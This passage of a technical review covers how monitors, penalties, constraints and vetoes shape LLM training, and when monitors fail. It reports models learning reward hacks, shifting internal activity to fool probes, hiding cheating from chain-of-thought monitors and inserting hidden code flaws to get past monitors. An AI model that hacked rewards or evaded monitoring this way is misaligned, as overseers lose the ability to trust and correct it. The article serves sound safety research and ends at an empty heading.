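If the penalty is weak, hacking may still increase the total reward, while a strong penalty gives the generator more to gain by changing how the monitor scores its outputs. To vary the strength, Wong and colleagues penalized outputs in proportion to the monitor's score, applied a fixed penalty above a threshold, or screened flagged outputs. They also changed the size of the penalty and the threshold. They measured the monitor's influence by the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 training steps.

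Hacking was less common in runs where the monitor had more influence (correlation −0.65). With more monitor influence, a generator trained against a probe was also more likely to shift its internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's scores, though this correlation was much weaker, at about 0.24. With a proportional penalty at twice the normal weight, 40% of runs degenerated until the model gave only incorrect answers.

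Screening with a probe completely prevented the internal shift, although some runs still produced hacks that the probe had misjudged from the start. A probe whose scores still mean the same thing after training is useful even if it doesn't stop every hack. Screening with judges, which read only the text, had no benefit.

Problem difficulty also mattered. Without a monitor, models learned to hack in every run on hard problems, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones. The penalty formula is consistent with this, because honest work gets more reward on average when it succeeds more often.

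The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. In the medical environment, this cut hacking by 22–23 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the more capable judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged there, and neither screening nor easier problems made up for that.

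### The dispute over training on monitors

Some researchers think developers should never train on certain monitors, particularly ones that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) or its internal activity. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sets out both sides and tentatively favours more training on monitors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI researchers found an example of the second outcome when they trained a model on programming tasks against a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in what it wrote. Developers can then be left with both the bad behaviour and a monitor that no longer reveals it.

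Neel Nanda, who co-authored both studies of penalties and screening, replies that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Training on judgements of a model's answers is standard practice, and he sees no basic reason to treat internal activity differently before testing it. Monitors of internal activity might also detect what answers don't show, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test.

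The monitor's quality seems to matter a great deal. FAR, an AI safety research group, ran an experiment in which developers used a lie detector when labelling answers for preference training. Reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. Using several different monitors may also help. When Anthropic trained a model to add hidden flaws to code, the model found ways around either a monitor of its code or a monitor of its reasoning, but it couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate against both at once. The monitor in OpenAI's experiment read the reasoning but not the actions, which may have made concealment unusually easy to learn.

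These results come from particular set-ups, and nobody knows whether 80% would be enough for a more capable model. They still make a blanket prohibition hard to justify. But they also give little support to penalizing a model whenever a monitor finds something, because the same method produced honesty in one case and evasion in another.

Much of the disagreement is about what evidence remains after training. If developers train on a monitor, its silence afterwards tells them little, since a well-behaved model and a model that had learned to evade the monitor would both pass. They can instead keep some monitors for evaluation only. Matt MacDermott, whose argument *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts, gives a numerical example. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every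 model that fails, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

If developers instead add the test to the training objective, and a model can easily learn to get around it, nearly every model passes and the chance stays at 10%. Discarding failed models is a veto applied to whole training runs. This is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so developers would need five or six training runs on average to get one that does.

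A second evaluation test with independent errors and the same accuracy would raise the 50% to 90%, but independence is hard to get. The judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost, so a similar held-out monitor may add much less than calculated. A monitor based on different evidence would be safer. Nanda expects developers who train against a fixed probe to still be able to train a fresh one afterwards for evaluation. He is more worried about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, which could teach the model to avoid any representation that a probe can read.

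Developers also have to test whether their monitors still work, and testing them on the generator's latest outputs can mislead. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies checks that cover only part of a task. Suppose a maths answer has to be both correct and in the right format, and a perfect format check scores well-formatted answers 1 and the rest 0. Developers measure how often the check scores a successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. If a share q of failed answers has the right format, the result is 1 − q/2. As the generator masters the format, q approaches 1 and the perfect check appears to do no better than chance.

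In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiment on grade-school maths problems, this measure fell from 0.92 to 0.51 for a learned format check, even though the check could still identify badly formatted answers almost perfectly. Retraining such a check on recent outputs can make it worse, because those outputs contain hardly any formatting errors to learn from. They recommend testing each check on the failures it's meant to catch and keeping old examples of those failures in its training data.

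After a monitor finds a problem, developers can repair the environment that rewarded the behaviour, or write a principle that rules it out and train the model to reason about that principle. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* says both are likely to cause less concealment than penalizing each flagged sample. It treats training away sloppy work and reward hacking as more acceptable than training away scheming, meaning hidden efforts to subvert human control. It also argues that developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

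### Maximizing one score within a limit on another

A fixed penalty forces developers to decide in advance how much reward a violation should cost. A constraint lets them state the result they want instead, such as the highest average helpfulness for which average harm stays below a limit. The standard method combines the two in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

(average helpfulness) − λ × (average harm − limit).

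The multiplier λ is never negative. Training alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm updates the generator to raise this expression, treating λ as a fixed penalty. Then it raises λ if average harm is above the limit and lowers λ if it is below. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the version with several limits, each with its own multiplier.

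Suppose a generator starts out equally likely to give careful answers, with helpfulness 1 and harm 0, and reckless ones, with helpfulness 2 and harm 1. With a KL penalty of strength τ = 1 and no limit on harm, the optimal generator is reckless 73% of the time. Subtracting harm times a multiplier λ from helpfulness makes the log odds of a reckless answer 1 − λ, so a multiplier of 2 reduces the reckless share to 27% and a multiplier of 4 reduces it to 5%. If average harm is limited to 10%, the multiplier settles at about 3.2, a value that a developer using a fixed penalty would have had to guess.

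When the generator meets the limit comfortably, the multiplier can fall to zero, and training then stops optimizing the harm score. The constraint then resembles a veto, which also doesn't distinguish between outputs that pass. But when the limit is binding, the constraint acts as a penalty, and the generator can meet it by exploiting errors in the harm score.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz et al. combine several preference models and try to keep training from pushing any model's score past the point where it stops being useful. They weight the models with Lagrange multipliers, which adjust during training. Each model's useful range depends on how its scores correlate with the others', so testing each model alone can give the wrong limits. They also propose a way to search for the limits during a single training run.

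*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one preference model. Developers first train generators without a KL penalty and record the preference model's score at the point where a gold model's rating peaks. They repeat this several times and use the most conservative result as the limit for the real run. The generator is then trained to reach that score but not exceed it, rather than to score as high as possible. Finding the limit requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and because the limit applies to the average score, individual answers can still exceed it.

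Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, put the limit on harm instead. Their labelers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, which raised agreement between labelers from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety. The researchers trained a preference model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons. They also trained the cost model on labels marking individual answers as "safe" or "unsafe", so that a positive cost means a harmful answer. Training on comparisons alone doesn't give the model a meaningful zero.

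"Safe RLHF" first states the goal as a veto, in which every answer must have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so the paper limits the average cost instead, which is a much weaker requirement. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the generator stays within an average limit of zero even though one answer violates the veto. For rare, severe harms, developers would still need something that checks each answer.

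The method worked well on average. Over three rounds starting from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5% on the researchers' test prompts, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round used new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts that the researchers had written to expose remaining weaknesses.

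Dai and colleagues tested the constraint more directly by comparing it with fixed penalties at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other, and moderate weights gave less improvement than the constraint did, as judged by GPT-4.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also found an advantage. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model.

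| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| The paper's own constrained method | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Training on helpfulness alone also made answers less harmful, so the two goals conflict less than the theory might suggest. The constrained methods were more helpful than PPO, which is odd because PPO optimized only helpfulness. A constraint can only rule out some of the possible generators, so part of the gap probably comes from how well each run trained.

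*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the usual guarantee for the Lagrangian method covers only an average over the generators that training passes through, and developers can't deploy an average of large models. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while average cost exceeds the limit. It proves that, with a suitable penalty, the optimal generator exceeds the limit by at most a small amount. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other ways to strengthen Safe RLHF, such as requiring the limit to hold with high confidence or constraining the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Its own method leaves the generator unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it writes.

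All these guarantees concern the cost the model assigns to an answer, which can differ from the harm the answer does. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximizes safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. In a test where the generator chose between two existing answers, average helpfulness rose from 0.24 points below the minimum to almost exactly the minimum, and the safety score also rose. Learned preference models supplied both scores, so the test shows that the algorithm can meet a limit on a score, but not that people would find the answers safer or more helpful.

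## Repeated search against a fixed veto

A veto can stay fixed while the system around it searches for outputs that pass. The search might consist of retries, a long series of steps, repeated training on accepted outputs, or revisions by the developers.

### Retrying until something passes

Let r be the share of a generator's answers to a prompt that are right, T the share of right answers that pass the veto, and F the share of wrong answers that pass. The acceptance rate is

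a = r × T + (1 − r) × F.

If the system draws again after each rejection and gives up after K tries, it returns an answer with probability 1 − (1 − a)^K. This probability is its coverage. The share of returned answers that are wrong is

(1 − r) × F / a.

K doesn't appear in this formula because rejecting one draw doesn't change the odds for the next. With r = 0.13, T = 1 and F = 0.25, the system returns an answer 35% of the time with one try and 99% of the time with ten. In both cases, 63% of the returned answers are wrong. But the user's chance of getting a wrong answer rises from 22% to 62%, because the system refuses less often.

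*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied retries on programming tasks. The veto was a benchmark's standard unit tests, which run a program on known inputs. A larger, hidden set of tests showed which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also dropped the decimal part of each number, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

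Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, which limits how much retries can help. If a strong model is right 80% of the time on its first try, and only 75% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model can't match it however many times it retries. Many of the weaker models were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

The share of false accepts also rose with the number of tries. This is consistent with the formula, which holds for each task separately, because the mix of unsolved tasks changes as tries accumulate. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this, with values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the generator gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The veto passes every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table is calculated from these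 values.

| Tries allowed | Tasks with an accepted program | Tasks with a correct accepted program | Tasks with a false accept | False accepts among accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 17% | 21% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| 10 | 99% | 71% | 28% | 28% |

Regardless of the number of tries, 3.6% of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% are wrong on hard tasks. The first try settles most of the easy tasks, so later tries go mainly to hard ones.

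The first try produces about five correct programs for each false accept, the second 1.4 and the third 0.7. If a hidden bug does twice as much harm as a correct program does good, the developer should stop after one try. If it does more than about five times as much, the developer shouldn't use the generator at all. In the experiment itself, when a false accept did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computing power.

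For some models the share of false accepts rose much more slowly, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't find an intuitive reason. The models are also old, and a current one would find most of these tasks easy. That changes r, but retries still can't lower the share of false accepts on a given task.

### Spending the extra draws on a stricter threshold

Developers with computing power to spare can raise the threshold instead of allowing more retries. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out how far this can go. As the threshold gets very strict, both T and F usually shrink towards zero, and what matters is the ratio between them. If T/F approaches L, the accuracy of accepted answers approaches

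r × L / (r × L + 1 − r).

With r = 0.2 and L = 10, the limit is 71%. Best-of-n has the same limit as n grows. If a higher score always means a higher chance of being right, the veto is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, and adding candidates never makes best-of-n less accurate. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy on maths problems rise and then fall as they added candidates, so their verifier must not have met this condition.

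A developer can't find L by testing lenient thresholds. Dorner and colleagues prove that results at low computing budgets usually can't establish whether performance will stop improving or eventually become perfect. On GSM8K, the system was equally accurate with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and a 32-billion-parameter one when it drew few answers, but the two accuracies diverged as it drew more.

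*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, by contrast, reports that random sampling, with the model checking its own answers, kept improving with scale and lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's o1-preview on popular reasoning benchmarks. This is consistent with the ceiling, which applies to a veto with fixed error rates. The researchers scaled up verification as well as sampling, so the error rates could improve too.

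### Many steps

An agent may produce hundreds of outputs in one task, which gives errors many chances to pass a veto that checks each output. In the earlier three-class example, the veto raised the share of disguised outputs (bad outputs with very high scores) from 0.1% to about 0.11%. Over 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one disguised output is about 10.7% with the veto and 9.5% without it. The veto works much better against plainly bad outputs, so the chance of at least one bad output of either kind falls from almost 100% to 49%.

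The worst-case bound for the whole task soon becomes useless. A veto can make each output up to 1/a times as likely, and therefore a sequence of H outputs up to (1/a)^H times as likely. With a ≈ 0.888, this factor is 3.3 for ten steps and about 145,000 for 100. The bound on the chance of at least one disguised output passes 100% at 30 steps, when the actual chance is 3.3%.

The bound is this loose because a single bad step is enough to do the harm in the example. It can be close to the true value when the harm requires a long, unbroken plan. Suppose a generator continues a harmful plan with probability 88% at each step, every step passes the veto, and the veto blocks nearly everything else the generator might do. Without the veto, the chance of completing 100 steps is about three in a million, because some other output almost always interrupts the plan. If the system redraws after each veto,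 the probability of continuing rises to about 99% per step, and the chance of completing the plan rises to 41%. To prevent this, a veto that judges each step alone would need to reject at least one of the plan's steps, even if all of them look harmless.

Checking only complete sequences avoids redraws at each step, but the number of attempts can grow exponentially with sequence length. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a method which at most doubles the probability of any single step can still make a whole sequence of H steps 2^H times as likely. Drawing complete sequences until one passes could then take 2^H attempts, while filtering at each step takes only a few draws per step.

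Vetoing complete texts and vetoing each step can also give different results. Suppose a generator starts a text in one of two ways, each half the time, and both openings pass. After the first opening, 90% of continuations pass, and after the second, 10% do. If the veto applies to complete texts, 90% of the texts that pass have the first opening. If it applies to each step, only half do, because the system keeps whichever opening it drew and redraws the continuation until one passes.

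A step-by-step method can avoid this if it uses the true chance that each partial text will lead to an acceptable ending. Developers usually have to estimate that chance with a learned model, and small errors add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three letters, a, b and c, where the only rule is that the text must not contain c. A correct sampler would choose a and b equally often. If the learned model's estimate is 10% too high for every partial text that ends in a, the sampler chooses a 52.4% of the time. Over 10,000 letters it produces about 5,238 a's, whereas a correct sampler would almost always produce between 4,850 and 5,150.

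The proposed remedy lets the system backtrack. At each point it either adds a token or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the learned model. If this random walk runs long enough, the complete texts it reaches have the right relative probabilities, even when the estimates for partial texts are wrong. On synthetic tasks and on writing test cases for Python programs, the method matched the intended distribution better than simpler methods. The method corrects errors in the intermediate checks but still relies on the final one, so a disguised answer that passes the final veto stays in the distribution.

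False rejects also build up when a system prunes partial solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that verifier-guided search beat plain repeated sampling when the number of samples was small, but fell behind as it grew. The paper attributes this to verifiers misjudging candidate solutions.

### Training on accepted outputs

Developers can train a generator on the outputs that pass a veto, then sample from the new generator and repeat. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes this as common practice after a model's initial training. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) compares several versions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains for a single round on correct solutions. Reward-ranked fine-tuning keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, which makes it a form of best-of-n.

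With perfect imitation, repeating the same veto has no further effect. After the first round, the generator produces only outputs that pass, in their original relative proportions, so the second round accepts all of them. In the three-class example, disguised answers stay at 0.11% after any number of rounds.

The effect of best-of-n selection compounds when it is repeated. If an output scores higher than a fraction u of the original outputs, all four candidates in a best-of-4 draw score below it with probability u^4. If the generator then learns to imitate best-of-4 and the system applies best-of-4 again, the probability becomes (u^4)^4 = u^16, and after a third round it is u^64. Three rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-64, although no round draws more than four candidates. The disguised share rises from 0.1% to 0.4% after one round, 1.6% after two and 6.2% after three.

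*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this property on purpose. The method trains a generator to imitate best-of-n, then repeats the process from the trained generator. In a summarization experiment, training towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 eventually stopped raising the score, while the repeated version kept raising it with n set to 2 or 4. Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemma 1.1 models with a variant based on best-of-2.

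Sessa and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers don't have to choose a large n in advance. But choosing n in advance also limits how much more likely an error can become. With n = 2, ten perfect rounds can make an error up to 1,024 times more likely, and twenty can make it up to about a million times more likely. Sessa and colleagues also warn that too large an n leads to overoptimization, so developers would need some other rule for when to stop.

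A veto becomes a target in the same way if developers raise its threshold each round, as they do when they always keep the better-scoring half of the current generator's outputs. The 50% acceptance rates multiply, so after nine rounds only the top 1/512 of the original outputs remain, and about half of those are disguised. After ten rounds, all of them are. If developers instead kept the score threshold fixed, the second round would be redundant.

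A fixed veto can keep selecting for a trick if the generator learns general strategies rather than particular answers. Suppose honest work passes on 66% of new prompts and the trick passes on 99%. Each round of training on fresh prompts then multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.5, so a trick that starts at 1% of attempts would reach 37% after ten rounds.

The same mechanism can help when the veto favours the better strategy, since an agent that looks up answers will usually pass more often than one that guesses. *Don't lie to your friends* still guards against lucky guesses. It first looks for sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, that reliably earn good rewards, and then chooses a training example that follows one of them. This keeps a guess from entering the training data merely because it was correct once.

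Yu and colleagues' sequential filter adds accepted answers to the prompt, which creates a similar feedback loop without retraining. One version waits until several answers have passed before using any as examples, so one early false accept should have less influence.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Retries and retraining start from whatever the generator produces, but a system that searches for the best way to reach a goal can also look for a way around a veto. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the result the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a site about mathematics and AI alignment, describes developers adding a penalty meant to exclude the action that best serves the system's goal and everything like it. The system may then choose the most similar action that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, a system told to produce happiness but barred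 from administering heroin is likely to find another drug with much the same effect.

Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are exploits, of 1,000 equally common kinds, and all of them score higher than any honest output. Developers find and block 990 kinds. If the generator only samples, the veto cuts exploits to about 0.01% of its outputs. If the system maximizes the score, it uses an exploit every time, both before and after the block, because it can switch to one of the ten remaining kinds.

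*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for the problem to recur:

- The system searches for actions that meet some criterion, so an action similar to a blocked one may meet it too.
- The range of possible actions is too complicated for developers to list every similar one. In noughts and crosses they could list them all.
- The system lacks a complete definition of what people value. A chess program doesn't have this problem, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

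The third condition is the most debatable for language models, which learn much about human values from text. The page accepts that if a system fully understood "low-value", developers could simply tell it to avoid low-value versions of X. But training may not make a system follow a rule it understands, and Wong and colleagues' models learned to produce outputs that their monitors misjudged. The page recommends having a system choose only among kinds of action that people have approved, rather than allowing everything except a list of banned kinds. This would limit the damage from unforeseen exploits, but it would also exclude many good actions that nobody has thought of.

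Developers can do this kind of search themselves. They test a system, revise it when they find a problem, and test again until it passes. In MacDermott's example from the previous section, a developer who keeps trying new training methods until a model passes has a 50% chance of releasing a misaligned one, compared with 9% for a developer who tries one method and gives up if the model fails.

Those figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, developers look at why a model failed and revise accordingly, which may fix the underlying problem or only the part the test detects. If their revisions raise the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50% without producing any additional aligned models, only one in six passing models is aligned. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a related incentive problem, in which each patch removes the problems developers can see today, so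 the system looks fixed until it becomes capable enough to find a way around the patches.

### Training a generator away from the boundary

When developers train a generator to avoid a guard's veto, an answer just inside the threshold earns as much as a clearly safe one. *Don't Walk the Line* argues that this pushes answers towards the threshold, where the guard makes most of its mistakes. It proposes Boundary Guidance, which rewards answers for being far from the threshold on either side:

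reward = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a preference model's helpfulness score, t is the guard's estimated probability that the answer is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. An answer with t = 0.45 gets 0.05 from the second term, and an answer with t = 0.05 gets 0.45. So does one with t = 0.95, because the guard will reliably block it. The paper proves that outputs at the threshold are worth least to the combined system if passing an output gets less valuable as t rises, blocking it gets more valuable, and the threshold is in the right place.

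The experiments used four small open models as generators and Llama Guard 2 as the guard. Training used 7,880 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would see, counting a blocked answer as harmless but unhelpful. The table shows results for the full reward and for a version without u. Before training, average helpfulness ranged from 2.13 to 2.77.

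| Generator | Harmfulness, full reward | Change in helpfulness, full reward | Harmfulness, guard term only | Change in helpfulness, guard term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 → 0.17 | +0.13 | 0.27 → 0.01 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 0.19 → 0.03 | +0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 → 0.04 | +0.03 | 0.07 → 0.01 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 → 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.14 → 0.05 | +0.04 |

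Harmfulness fell for every generator, and the three larger ones stayed about as helpful as before. With the guard term alone, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything, which is an easy way to get a low t. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with a much smaller guard also reduced its helpfulness, from 2.99 to 2.10 with a guard of 2 billion parameters.

It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from the boundary term. Generators trained on the preference model's score alone had mixed results compared with those trained on the full reward. The guard-only version did at least as well as the preference model alone, which is better evidence for the idea.

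Another variant rewarded answers for being more clearly unsafe when a classifier had marked the prompt as unsafe, on the theory that the guard would block them more easily. Harmfulness rose for the three larger generators, from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest, because the guard missed some of the worse answers. All four generators also became less helpful.

Boundary Guidance makes the guard's score a target, even though the guard still acts as a veto after training. A disguised answer with t = 0.01 earns 0.49 from the guard term, more than a harmless answer that the guard is uncertain about. *Don't Walk the Line* acknowledges that training could produce more answers that the guard confidently misclassifies. GPT-4.1's ratings suggest that this wasn't common in the experiments, though GPT-4.1 could share some of the guard's blind spots. The paper leaves open what happens when developers train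 with one guard and deploy another. Testing this would help show how much the gains depend on mistakes specific to the first guard.

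## Do critics fail more gracefully than generators?

Developers often trust an imperfect model to check outputs when they wouldn't trust it to produce them. A model in this role is a critic, whether it is a preference model, a guard or a language model that gives verdicts in words. The case for trusting critics rests on three separate claims:

- Judging an answer is easier than producing one.
- A critic's errors do less harm when nothing searches for them.
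- A wrong rejection is cheaper and easier to notice than a wrong action.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

### The generation–verification gap

The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. In Sudoku, for example, filling in a grid takes search, while checking a finished one takes a single pass over its rows, columns and boxes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a verifier can build a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the gap is due to the computation that searching requires.

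A model can also learn to check answers without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for language models that score an answer by the probability they assign to it. Such a model can learn to separate right answers from wrong ones while its chance of giving a right answer grows by at most a constant factor. If that factor were 10 and the chance started at one in a billion, the model would verify answers well but still almost never solve the problem.

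On some tasks, producing an answer is easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two graphs (networks of points and lines) that don't have the same structure. A generator needs only one such pair and can pick an easy one, such as two graphs with different numbers of lines. A verifier has to judge correctly any pair that someone submits, including pairs that differ only subtly.

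In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured verifier gain for 37 models on nine benchmarks. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a generator is right 50% of the time and 70% of the answers that pass the veto are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were largest for logic puzzles and school mathematics, and smaller for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

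In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap between recognizing and recalling facts, mainly for facts that a model has seen a moderate number of times. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease. The models learned to recognize each fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap on basketball scores from around 2013. It gave the right score half the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas Lu and colleagues' verifiers judged mistakes that models had made, which may be harder to spot.

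A critic can also keep approving outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training data, the models switched to giving the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

### Mathematics, where the gap can reverse

The evidence from advanced mathematics is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard problems, and the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, though, because accepting every step would have made the two shares equal.

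*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing university-level proofs and on judging 888 expert-marked proofs by other models. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but also 62% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, the best at writing proofs, accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones. Nearly all of its wrong rejections were for trivial matters such as notation or steps that mathematicians conventionally leave out.

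On 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests, models that wrote better proofs tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (correlation 0.78) but worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49). Skill at writing proofs was therefore only weakly correlated with overall skill at judging them (0.21). The comparison covers only eleven models and settings, and newer models have since appeared.

The gap reversed in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo et al., 2026). Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of a set of maths problems. They then graded solutions that had the right final answer but broken reasoning, for example because the researchers had deleted an essential step or shuffled the steps. OpenAI's o1 marked only 25% of these solutions as flawed, GPT-5 marked 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, marked 83%. On an easier set of problems, 195 people solved 81%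 and graded 75% of the flawed solutions correctly.

The models often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the final answers matched. In one case, GPT-6 Astra credited a student with an equation the student never wrote. When the researchers replaced open models' internal representation of a right answer with that of a wrong one, many of their verdicts flipped.

These mistakes wouldn't matter for a veto that only has to block wrong final answers. People were also close to chance at noticing a missing step, so some of the omissions may have been easy to excuse. The result is more worrying for a critic that judges whether a plan or an argument is sound, since a bad one can end in a conclusion the critic already rates as correct.

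A critic is also less reliable at judging answers it couldn't have produced itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a model compare answers written with and without the help of a user's feedback. The model preferred the better-informed answer 87.7% of the time when it could have found the improvement itself, and 72.2% of the time when it couldn't, which is still well above chance. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) gives a reason for the drop, using the example of mathematics. A grader that can't solve a problem can find a gap in a proof but can't tell how hard the gap would be to fill.

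Developers can lose the advantage of checking if they also ask a model to write the criteria. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a specification means generating from scratch rather than judging, as applying one does, and a model can silently leave out acceptable answers.

### Blind spots that critics and generators share

In use, a veto has to catch its own generator's mistakes, which are not a random sample of all mistakes. If both models are wrong about the same things, the veto will pass more bad answers than a general test suggests.

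In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even in a fresh conversation that didn't reveal who had written the answer. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. A verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would therefore accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

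Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. Their method finds a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, has the model report that detail without seeing either answer, and uses the report to judge the proposed answer. Its rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that re-solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer.

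Some blind spots depend on how the developer presents the answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct the same error when it appears to come from someone else, with an average blind spot of 64.5%. Presenting the answer as another author's work is worth trying, though it wouldn't fix the errors that Jin and colleagues' models accepted without knowing the author.

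Using a different model as the critic helps more. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a verifier in another model family, and the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. But different models still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites that research as finding that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong options. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grow more alike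 as models improve, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

Using a different type of critic may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with models built to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Shared errors limit how many bad answers a panel of critics can catch. Suppose each of three critics wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of bad answers pass. But if 10% of bad answers fool all three and the remaining errors are independent, about 10% pass. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about averaging judges' scores, which cancels individual errors but not errors that every judge makes.

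Kong and colleagues' own verifier shows how strong this effect can be when the critics are copies of one model. It judges each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. A single pass accepted 23% of invalid proofs. If the errors in each pass were independent, the verifier would have accepted almost no invalid proofs, but it accepted 15%.

### Turner's argument about evaluators

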